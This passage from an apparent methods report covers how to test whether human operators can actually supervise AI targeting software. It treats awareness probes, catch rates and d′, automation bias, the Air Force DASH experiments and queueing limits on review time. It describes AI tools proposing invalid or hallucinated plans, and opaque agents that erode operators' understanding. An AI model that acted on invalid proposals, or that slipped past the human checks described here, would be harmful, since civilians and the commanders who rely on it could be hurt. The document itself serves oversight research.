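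| AI's next action | Which vehicle will the software rank first if the launcher drives away? | Rerun with the launcher removed |
| AI's limits | For which of these four nominations is the label least reliable in the present weather? | Error rates from developmental testing |
| What the AI did not see | Which parts of the search area has the software not scanned in the past hour, and what do you know to be there that it has not detected? | Sensor coverage log and scenario script |

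The last question is the hardest to answer, because a screen full of detections does not show what is missing. The question has two parts because software can miss an object in two ways. It may never have received an image of the object's location, which a coverage map could show the operator, or it may have received the image and failed to detect the object, in which case the operator can learn of it only from another source. To test the second part fairly, testers could put a school bus in the scenario, remove its detection from the display and include a patrol report that mentions it. An operator who has read the report and connected it with the map will mark the bus.

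Testers can also check an operator's mental model of the software before the scenario starts. They could show the operator 40 images, ask which ones the software will mislabel, and compare the answers with the software's actual labels. An operator who does no better than chance does not know where the software is weak, so they would have to check everything with the same care, and will probably not check anything carefully enough.

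### What the other measures miss

Real-time probes avoid the freeze. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the screens stay on, the operator accepts a question when ready, and testers time the correct answers. These times partly measure how quickly the operator can look things up, which is useful in a targeting cell but different from already knowing the answer. SPAM also misses the busiest moments, when supervision is most likely to fail, because the operator can put off a question until things calm down. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM detected expected differences only 64 per cent of the time. It was also more disruptive than SAGAT. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT.

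After the mission, operators can rate how well they understood the situation, usually on a questionnaire such as the Situational Awareness Rating Technique. These self-ratings are quick and easy to collect, but people do not know what they failed to notice. Across the studies that Moens and colleagues cover, the ratings had no significant overall correlation with SAGAT scores. They seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who did well on the task tend to rate their awareness higher afterwards. According to Green and colleagues, most awareness measurement in US operational testing nevertheless uses surveys. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside probes, because an operator who misunderstands the situation is more dangerous if confident than if unsure.

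Eye tracking continuously records where the operator looked, without interrupting the task. But people can look straight at an ambulance and take it for a military truck. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation. Eye tracking is better at ruling awareness out. If an operator approved a target without ever looking at the raw image, the eye-tracking record is enough to show that the operator did not check it.

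Testers also can't assume that a crew that hit the right targets understood what was going on. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate link between awareness and task performance. The link could be weaker still with good software, because a crew that approves everything will mostly be right.

Green and colleagues propose a measure that would fit into a normal exercise. Commanders already list the information they most need, and units report back on it, so testers could score those reports for completeness, accuracy and speed against the actual situation. Nobody has validated this measure yet. Two years after their paper, DoD told testers in its autonomy guidebook to measure perception, comprehension and projection with established metrics. It also conceded that its models and measures for teams of humans and machines were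 "not yet comprehensive or mature".

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who have to take a task back from a machine tend to do worse than people who did it themselves throughout. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley describes it as losing track of the state of both the automation and whatever it controls.

In a classic 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system (software that gives advice from programmed rules) at several levels of automation, then made the system fail. People with low awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. More automation was associated with lower awareness and worse performance after the failure, with a rank correlation of −0.84 in each case, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from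 actively working on the problem to passively watching the system's solution. Keeping people partly in control reduced the loss.

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and averaged the rank correlations with each outcome. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments) and with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine). For awareness the average was −0.29, from 11 experiments, but results varied, with five finding a loss, four no effect and two a gain. One of the two gains was in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a 30-person experiment by Endsley herself and Kaber.

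Their most quoted finding is that a failure harms performance more when automation chooses actions than when it only analyses information. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation between the change and performance after a failure was −0.90. If that is right, a failure should do more harm in software that proposes which target to strike with which weapon than in software that only labels vehicles. But the figure is fragile, because only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Manzey had worked on both.

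Another reason for caution is that all but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The awareness figure also combines probe scores with errors such as following wrong advice, which makes it weaker evidence that lost awareness causes such errors. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces at all, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones do not. Researchers still build on the basic trade-off, as Johnson (2025) does for industrial work. It seems reasonable to treat the trade-off as a risk to check for in each targeting system, and to expect its size to vary a great deal.

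The experiments also studied a kind of failure that is unusually easy to notice. When an expert system breaks down, its users know they have to take over. But when targeting software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, it keeps running normally, and the operator has to notice the error without being alerted.

### Whether transparent displays help

One proposed remedy is to show operators more of what the software is doing. Many designers follow a three-tier model: the software's goals and current actions, the reasons for them, and the outcomes it projects. Some displays also show how uncertain the software is.

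van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on such displays, about half of them with military tasks such as controlling drones. Nine experiments measured awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. The results were most promising for people who respond to proposals from the software or supervise its work, and for them the extra information generally did not add to mental workload. This is better than two earlier reviews, of five experiments each, had suggested. Both had found inconsistent results, and one had found signs of a workload cost in the pupils of participants' eyes.

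*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a more recent experiment in which 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the missions, participants saw only how the software weighted the three criteria. For the other half, they also saw which environmental factors it had considered and how it expected them to affect each vehicle. With the fuller display, they distinguished correct from incorrect recommendations more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload.

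The effect is modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes a new experiment planned around an effect on accuracy of 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers took from their own earlier studies and called small to medium. Tatasciore and colleagues also acknowledge that the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the software in two of their own studies, and that Bhaskara and colleagues found it made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

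Showing uncertainty has done less well. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the participants also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation. Overall, this made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, and it did not make the fuller display work any better. Participants did use the information. When the software was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its wrong recommendations, but also more of its right ones. Bartlett and McCarley likewise found no benefit from showing confidence as a rating, a percentage or odds. In McGuirl and Sarter's study, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft followed wrong advice less often when they could see the system's current confidence, but a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

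So transparency probably helps, but a programme office should not assume that adding a panel showing the software's reasons solves the problem. The evidence comes largely from simulations with students, and the 2024 experiment measured whether people made the right choice, not what they knew. Its participants also met a wrong recommendation about once every four missions, often enough to keep them alert. An operator whose software is wrong on only one target in fifty may stop reading the reasons.

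### Awareness of a false picture

In the vehicle experiment, the software sometimes drew the wrong conclusion, but the facts on the screen were all true and gave participants enough information to notice the error. An operator reviewing targets often can't rely on this. If the model has labelled a lorry as a launcher, the map and summary also show a launcher. The list of reasons may mention long tubes, a nearby firing site and a radio intercept, all of which could be true of a lorry carrying pipes through a war zone.

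Suppose testers freeze the scenario and ask what is at the edge of the village, and the operator says "a launcher". If the testers took their answer key from the system's own log, the operator gets full marks, but the score shows only that the operator read the screen carefully.

Testers can detect this by scoring every answer twice, once against what the screen shows and once against the truth. In the invented example below, 12 operators each answer 25 questions. The screen is right on 20 questions and wrong on five.

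| | Screen right (240 answers) | Screen wrong (60 answers) | All 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the screen | 228 | 42 | 270 (90 per cent) |
| Answers that match the truth | 228 | 12 | 240 (80 per cent) |

Operators knew the truth in only 12 of the 60 cases where the screen was wrong, or 20 per cent. That is the figure that matters for supervision, even though the 90 per cent would meet the example threshold for understanding and the 80 per cent looks respectable. Testers can calculate the 20 per cent figure only if they know the truth independently of the system and deliberately include cases where the system is wrong.

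DoD's guidebook advises testers of human-in-the-loop systems to focus on whether the interface communicates recommendations effectively and allows informed decisions. This is not quite the same test, because a well-designed interface can effectively communicate a wrong label.

AI agents like those in Agent Network make the problem worse, because a commander could answer every question about the options presented and still know nothing of the reports the agents passed over. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that such agents also erode the operator's mental model, because they are opaque, adapt over time and delegate work to one another. An agent that keeps a memory may behave differently next week with no software update, so what an operator learned about its weak points in training may no longer hold.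 Richard and colleagues leave open how to test supervision of these systems, partly because judging whether operators trust the agents too much requires a stable record of how well the agents perform.

A low score on the cases where the screen is wrong can have two causes, and testers need to separate them. The operator may have had the patrol report or the raw image and not used it, in which case better training, a clearer layout or more time might help. Or the operator may have had only the AI's summary, in which case a more diligent person would have scored no better. The remedy then is to give the operator a source that the software has not filtered and run the test again.

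## Deciding: measuring whether the operator catches the AI's errors

An operator can understand a target well and still make the wrong decision about it. An operator who suspects from a patrol report that a supposed launcher is a lorry may still approve the strike because the software has been right all morning and the queue of targets is long. Testers therefore have to measure decisions separately from understanding. They can learn almost nothing about supervision from the share of recommendations the operator approved, although this is the easiest figure to collect because it is already in the system log.

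### Two operators with the same approval rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Operator A examines them and rejects 73, including 35 of the wrong ones. Operator B has stopped examining them but knows that approving everything would raise questions, so he or she rejects 73 at random. About four of those will be wrong.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
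| Recommendations approved | 927 (92.7 per cent) | 927 (92.7 per cent) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 35 of 50 | About 4 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 38 of 950 | About 69 of 950 |
| Catch rate | 70 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| False rejection rate | 4 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 15 | About 46 |

B misses three times as many errors, but the two approval rates are identical. Even a 99 per cent approval rate could mean either a careless operator or excellent software. Fast approvals, such as the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza, are a reason for suspicion but do not show how many errors got through.

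The share of correct decisions is also misleading. Operator A decided correctly 947 times out of 1,000. Someone who approved everything without reading it would have been correct 950 times but caught none of the 50 errors. This can happen whenever errors are rare, so testers should report the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, turns these two rates into two more useful numbers. Sensitivity is how well the operator can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Bias is how readily the operator rejects recommendations, whether they are right or wrong.

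The theory assumes that each recommendation makes the operator more or less suspicious. Wrong ones cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look convincing and some genuine launchers look odd. The operator rejects whatever exceeds a certain level of suspicion. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Researchers call it d′ ("d-prime"):

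d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.04) is −1.75, so d′ is about 2.3. For B the two rates are equal and d′ is 0, so B either cannot distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones or isn't trying. An operator with a d′ of 1 who caught 69 per cent of errors would also reject about 31 per cent of the correct recommendations.

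The usual measure of bias, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is zero for a neutral operator and positive for one who leans towards approval. c is 0.6 for A and 1.5 for B.

Separating d′ from c helps in choosing a remedy. In the earlier threshold example, the quick review had the same rates as operator A. The strict review caught 90 per cent of errors and wrongly rejected 20 per cent of good targets, which gives a d′ of 2.1 and a c of −0.2. The strict reviewers were therefore more willing to reject targets than the quick ones, but no better at recognising errors. Telling a crew to be more careful may only make them more willing to reject, whereas a second source of intelligence could raise d′.

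Operators can be right to lean towards approval. When one recommendation in 20 is wrong, there are 19 right ones for every wrong one, so under the same assumptions a neutral threshold is best only if approving a wrong target is 19 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. If it is less bad than that, leaning towards approval is better. A commander who thinks it is 100 times as bad should want operators who lean towards rejection.

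Testers should also report d′ separately for each type of error, because an operator might score 3 on lorries mislabelled as launchers and 0.5 on well-made decoys. The formula gives no finite value when an operator catches every error or none, which often happens in small tests. Testers then have to apply a statistical correction or report only the raw counts.

### Automation bias, complacency and calibrated reliance

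Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it is wrong. In a 2004 paper on decision aids for time-critical military work, the engineer Mary Cummings warned that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the lorry as a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the software gave no alert. If the software normally warns about protected buildings but misses a clinic, an operator may approve the strike because no warning appeared. Omissions are harder to test because there is no recommendation to reject, so testers have to record whether the operator raised the problem unprompted.

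A related problem is complacency, where the operator checks the software less than its reliability justifies. This often causes no harm for a long time, because most of the unchecked recommendations are right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This somewhat supports the earlier worry that a better model could lead to more wrong strikes.

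People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject software that is more reliable than their own judgment. Such a false rejection can kill civilians as well as lose a valid target. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

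An operator whose reliance is calibrated avoids both mistakes by following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Approving the correct proportion of recommendations is not enough. Suppose fog makes the software wrong on 30 per cent of its recommendations, and an operator who knows this rejects 30 per cent of them at random. The approval rate matches the software's reliability, but the operator still approves 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations.

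### The aircraft-identification experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden.

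After each answer, most participants received a recommendation that the survey attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right. Some rounds included no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those advised by an AI, the predicted switching rate was 20 per cent for people with almost no background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched less often after AI advice (18 per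 cent) than people who had identified none correctly (over 25 per cent).

These figures are weak evidence of whether people catch errors, because those who switch may be correcting a mistake or making one. The participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has no good basis for rejecting advice, so following it isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

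Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It seems to be the closest published research has come to measuring the bias in serving personnel, although the cadets are future officers rather than people who work in targeting.

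In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates, adjusted for differences between the groups, were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

The study counts cadets as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. There were only two possible answers, so cadets whose first answer was wrong already agreed with the wrong advice and had nothing to switch. The study seems to count them as correctly rejecting the advice, even though they ended up with the wrong answer. The 8.3 per cent figure therefore does not mean that cadets caught the other 92 per cent of the errors.

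The same rule distorts the study's figures for algorithm aversion, which are 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. Many of these were probably trials in which the participant had been right from the start and the AI agreed. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that cadets were less likely than civilians to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but it doesn't provide a catch rate or a false rejection rate for either group.

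The advice was also wrong about half the time. Operators of fielded software would encounter errors far less often and might be less alert to them.

### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

Kahn and colleagues also asked both groups how they felt about AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 and the civilians' was 0.59. The civilians were about twice as likely as the cadets to switch to a wrong answer, but a tester who had only the questionnaires would have expected the two groups to rely on the AI about equally, or perhaps the cadets slightly more. In the combined sample, attitudes to AI did not significantly predict who made this error.

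This is not very surprising, because the questionnaire asked about AI in general, including whether it was exciting or sinister. Questions about a particular system would probably do better. But supervision depends on relying on the software at the right times, and even a perfect measure of trust would show only how much an operator relies on it. Operators A and B could honestly give the same answer to "How much do you trust this system?"

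Testers can learn more by asking the operator how likely each recommendation is to be right. If an operator says "90 per cent" for 100 recommendations, about 90 of them should be right. Testers can compare these answers with the truth and also check whether the operator was less confident about the wrong recommendations.

### What changes reliance

Explaining an AI's recommendations reduced over-reliance in some studies and increased it in others, according to earlier research reviewed in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Explanations can make medical staff more confident in an AI even when the staff consider the explanations poor. They may help more when the task is difficult or the stakes are high, because people then have more reason to read them.

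**Confidence scores.** In the earlier experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people rejected more of the low-confidence advice, both right and wrong. In signal-detection terms, low scores changed their bias more than their sensitivity. Descriptions of how well developers have tested a system can also affect reliance. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. (The study's text and tables disagree about overall switching rates, so these levels are uncertain.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. The cadets' response would be sensible if the adviser had a real test record. If a programme office tells operators that their software has passed its tests, they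 may check it less, even if those tests didn't cover the conditions they face.

**Training.** The cadets' results are encouraging, since West Point teaches all its students about working with AI, but no one assigned that training at random. The cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, and took the survey three years after them. The difference in errors remained after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, so training is a plausible explanation, though there may be others. The nine-country results are a reason for some caution about short courses, because people with a moderate background in AI switched more often than people with almost none. An armed force could test the effect of training fairly cheaply by giving the course to a randomly chosen half of a group of operators, then testing everyone with the same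 seeded errors.

Some systems hide the AI's answer until the user has made a provisional decision. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, this can make people less likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. It can therefore raise both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Users also tend to find such systems less useful.

Time pressure complicates the choice of whether to show the AI's answer before or after the operator decides. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction first, and found that people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues had people decide first, and found that people with more time were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation. In both studies, people with less time seem to have stuck with the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues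 found that showing the AI's answer first saved time under pressure, with similar accuracy. None of the participants in these three studies were experts in the tasks.

All participants in the aircraft experiments decided before seeing the advice, so those experiments cannot show whether deciding first helps. They may also understate the problem for software like Maven, whose users often first see an object with a box and a label already on it.

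### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, in July and August 2025, six companies and one military team built tools that match weapons to targets. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them.

Officials gave different impressions of the results. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that it generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. One tool's recommendations were 70 per cent valid, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. Soon afterwards, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran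 the experiment, was more reserved. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the AI's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For instance, a tool might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud.

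Both accounts could be true. Software can be as accurate as people and still propose many bad plans if people do too. But the same error rate matters more when there are more plans to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30 per cent were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad options, and no crew could read all the options. Some other part of the software would have to choose which ones the crew saw.

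In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action. Evaluators considered 48 per cent of these viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute and reached 97 per cent, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the team had observed no hallucinations.

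Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them, using unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Many participants were trained mainly in air operations but had to plan for other domains too. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The 97 per cent is the best of several results, and the article gives no average.

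The published accounts don't report how many of the AI's invalid plans the crews rejected, or how many valid ones, though these are the most important figures for assessing supervision. The omission is more serious because only 48 per cent of the human plans were valid. Crews may still recognise most invalid plans, since checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but they may also miss the same problems they overlook in their own plans.

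Henley reports that operators' trust rose as the experiment went on. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point, so he or she trusted the system more. That may be reasonable, but without a catch rate the Air Force cannot tell whether the operators also got better at finding the system's errors.

Two further experiments in 2026 have not filled the gap. In May, the Air Force combined several of the earlier tools in one event. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early trends showed much faster decisions and that analysis was continuing. A later DASH experiment put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that researchers collected data on the crew's workload, but gives no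 figures on how many of the AI's errors the crew caught. The Air Force could probably produce those figures without a new experiment if it kept the AI's plans, the evaluators' verdicts and a record of what each crew accepted.

### Whether ranked options steer the commander

A commander's decision is harder to score because there may be no wrong option to catch. Software might present three lawful ways to deal with the launcher: strike it now with a small bomb, wait for the family next door to leave, or block the road it needs to escape. Reasonable officers could choose any of these, but the software can still influence the choice by listing one first, marking it "recommended" or leaving out a fourth option.

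Testers can measure this influence by giving comparable commanders the same map, reports, images and time, and randomly assigning the order in which the software lists the options. They could then compare how often commanders choose an option when it is listed first and when it is listed last.

Suppose that 30 commanders see "wait" at the top of the list and 15 of them choose it. Another 30 see it at the bottom and 6 choose it. Ranking "wait" first instead of last has raised the share who choose it from 20 to 50 per cent, although nothing about the launcher or the family has changed. If the ranking had no influence, any difference would be due to chance.

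Some movement towards the option ranked first is reasonable, because a good ranking contains information. Testers should therefore also vary the ranking's quality, for example by having the software put a clearly inferior option first in some scenarios. A commander who moves 30 points towards the first option when it is good and 5 when it is bad is using the software sensibly, but one who moves 30 points in both cases is letting the software choose.

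Two more groups would help explain the result. One would see the same ranking from a human staff officer, which would show whether the AI has any special influence, since staff officers have always steered commanders by choosing what to put first. The other could write down its preferred action before seeing any options. If many commanders in this group think of blocking the road, but hardly anyone mentions it when the software leaves it off the list, the list is narrowing commanders' choices. The options that Agent Network presents could have the same effect.

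This test reverses the earlier one, which kept the proposal the same and changed the number of people in the houses. Commanders should normally respond much more to a change in the number of civilians at risk than to a change in the order of a list. Running both tests with the same commanders would show which change affects their decisions more.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the ranking test with military commanders. The published DASH accounts do not describe one, and Richard and colleagues do not assess supervision. The aircraft experiments come closest, because they randomly varied the advice people received about an aircraft. But their participants judged a single label with a correct answer, which is much simpler than choosing between several defensible plans.

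### Comparing the team with unaided humans

Defenders of AI targeting reasonably reply that human staffs make mistakes too, so it is unfair to compare an AI-assisted crew with perfection. If unaided staff choose the wrong target 8 per cent of the time and an AI-assisted crew 2 per cent of the time, relying on unaided staff would mean more wrong strikes for the same number of attacks.

Some evidence suggests that AI assistance helps experts under pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured patients and limited time to decide on emergency treatment. The providers were more likely to decide correctly when shown AI-organised information and recommendations than with no AI support, and took no longer, even though the recommendations were occasionally wrong. With AI-organised information alone, they did not do significantly better than with no support,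 or significantly worse than with both information and recommendations.

However, in 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, particularly on decision-making tasks. When the AI is better than the person, the person's changes can easily make the result worse.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. The human can take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or rely on it well enough that the two together outperform either alone. Armed forces tend to promise error detection but then present evidence that humans working with the AI outperformed unaided humans.

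The two operators from the beginning of the section show why that evidence is not enough. In this example, unaided staff would be wrong about 8 per cent of the targets they approve. The table shows the share of approved targets that would be wrong with AI assistance, in good conditions and in conditions where the software fails more often. It assumes that the operators' catch and false rejection rates stay the same.

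| | Software wrong on 5 per cent of recommendations | Software wrong on 30 per cent of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with operator A | 1.6 per cent | 12 per cent |
| AI with operator B | 5 per cent | 30 per cent |

In good conditions, both operators do better than the unaided staff, even though B isn't supervising anything. Both would therefore pass a test that only compared the results of unaided and AI-assisted teams. When the software gets worse, B approves nearly four times as many wrong targets as the unaided staff would, assuming the staff's error rate stays at 8 per cent. A does much better than B but still worse than the staff, so the right decision at that point is to stop using the software.

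The reply is therefore a good reason to include unaided crews in the test, but testers should still measure the catch rate. They need to compare the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same targets, and repeat the comparison in conditions where the AI does badly.

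## Time and workload: how much one operator can supervise

Operator A caught 70 per cent of the software's errors, but might catch half as many with 20 seconds per target or at the end of a night shift. The launcher's assurance case therefore included the claim that the crew can finish a proper check before having to decide, even when proposals arrive at the highest rate expected in combat.

### The time budget

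An operator has to notice a recommendation, understand it, check it, decide, and transmit the decision. All of this has to fit into the intervention window, which runs from the moment a problem becomes visible to the last moment at which anyone can still change the action. Suppose that software has mislabelled a lorry as a launcher, and that the crew has 150 seconds before the strike becomes irreversible:

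| Step | What the operator does | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sees that a new proposal has arrived | 20 seconds |
| Understand | Reads the proposed target, weapon and aim point | 25 seconds |
| Check | Compares the raw image with the patrol report | 50 seconds |
| Decide | Accepts or rejects the proposal | 15 seconds |
| Transmit | Sends the decision and confirms that it arrived | 10 seconds |
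| **Total** | | **120 seconds** |

A crew that takes 120 seconds on average to check a proposal can still often miss a 150-second limit. Suppose testers time 100 proposals and find that 80 take 90 seconds and 20 take 240 seconds. The mean is 120 seconds, 30 seconds under the limit, but the crew is too late 20 times. The slow proposals are probably wrong more often than the fast ones, because confirming a real launcher is usually quicker than working out that a supposed launcher is a lorry. If 10 of the 100 proposals are wrong and 8 of those are slow, the crew finishes in time for 80 per cent of all proposals but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

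Testers need the whole distribution of times operators take, separately for right and wrong recommendations. The time available also varies, for example when a radio link fails, so testers should compare it with the time needed on each strike. They should also time the whole sequence from start to finish, because adding up the slowest times for each step would usually be too pessimistic. The steps rarely all go badly at once, though they may when the operator is exhausted.

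The time an operator takes to notice a proposal is the easiest part to leave out of a measurement, because a system log may start the clock only when the operator opens the proposal. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured this kind of delay. Twelve people, most of them officer trainees or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. They lost an average of 264 seconds to problems they had not noticed, apparently per half-hour session. The standard deviation was 240 seconds, so some people lost very little time and others lost many minutes. On average, they spent 82 seconds working on problems they had noticed, and left drones waiting for 35 seconds while they dealt with other drones.

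The effect of a late check depends on what the system does when nobody answers. If a strike needs approval, a late check means a missed target, but if the strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, it can mean hitting the lorry. One version of the software in the drone experiment armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

### A queue of recommendations

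Recommendations can also queue even when the operator has enough time in the hour to review them all. Suppose an operator receives 30 an hour and takes an average of 90 seconds to review each one. That is 45 minutes of work per hour, but recommendations arrive at uneven intervals, and when three arrive together, at least two have to wait.

The simplest queueing model assumes that recommendations arrive at random, and that one operator reviews them in order and never abandons any. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. This operator can complete 40 reviews an hour, so:

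mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (40 − 30) hours = 6 minutes

share taking longer than 5 minutes = e^(−10 × 5/60) ≈ 43 per cent

The average recommendation therefore waits four and a half minutes before its 90-second review begins. If the launcher will drive away in five minutes, the operator will be too late 43 per cent of the time, despite being idle for a quarter of every hour.

If arrivals double to 60 an hour, the operator can't keep up, and the backlog grows by about 20 an hour. A recommendation that arrives one hour in will wait about 30 minutes. The table shows this case and others.

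| Recommendations per hour | Operator's time in use | Mean time in the system | Longer than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 per cent | 3 minutes | 19 per cent |
| 30 | 75 per cent | 6 minutes | 43 per cent |
| 36 | 90 per cent | 15 minutes | 72 per cent |
| 60 | All of it | Keeps growing | Eventually almost all |
| 60, with two operators sharing the queue | 75 per cent | 3.4 minutes | 23 per cent |
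| 60, with reviews cut to 45 seconds | 75 per cent | 3 minutes | 19 per cent |

The last row is the most worrying. An operator who halves the time spent on each review can process 60 recommendations an hour with shorter delays than at 30. A manager watching only the delays would think that supervision had improved. That may be true if a better display makes checking quicker by putting the raw image and the patrol report side by side, but the operator may instead have stopped opening the raw image. Testers can tell the difference by measuring the catch rate at each arrival rate.

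The example threshold in the assurance case required that the operator have enough time to review 95 per cent of proposals. With a five-minute window, this operator could meet it only if recommendations arrived at no more than about four an hour, and at that rate would be idle 90 per cent of the time. This is partly due to the assumed spread of review times, since about 4 per cent of reviews would take more than five minutes even with no queue. If every review took exactly 90 seconds, the mean time in the system at 30 recommendations an hour would be 3.75 minutes instead of 6. Testers should therefore replace the textbook distribution with the crew's actual review times.

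Real queues can be better than the model if operators deal with urgent items first, or worse if many items arrive together, as when one satellite pass produces 40 detections. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that busier operators took longer to notice waiting uncrewed vehicles, and that a simulation predicted the results more accurately when it included this delay. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) reports an experiment on remote help for automated vehicles at roadworks, in which the average wait rose with the number of requests and also depended on how operators gave the vehicles their instructions.

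The average share of time an operator is busy is a poor guide to these delays. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots would occupy one shared operator for 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages do not limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long the waits can be.

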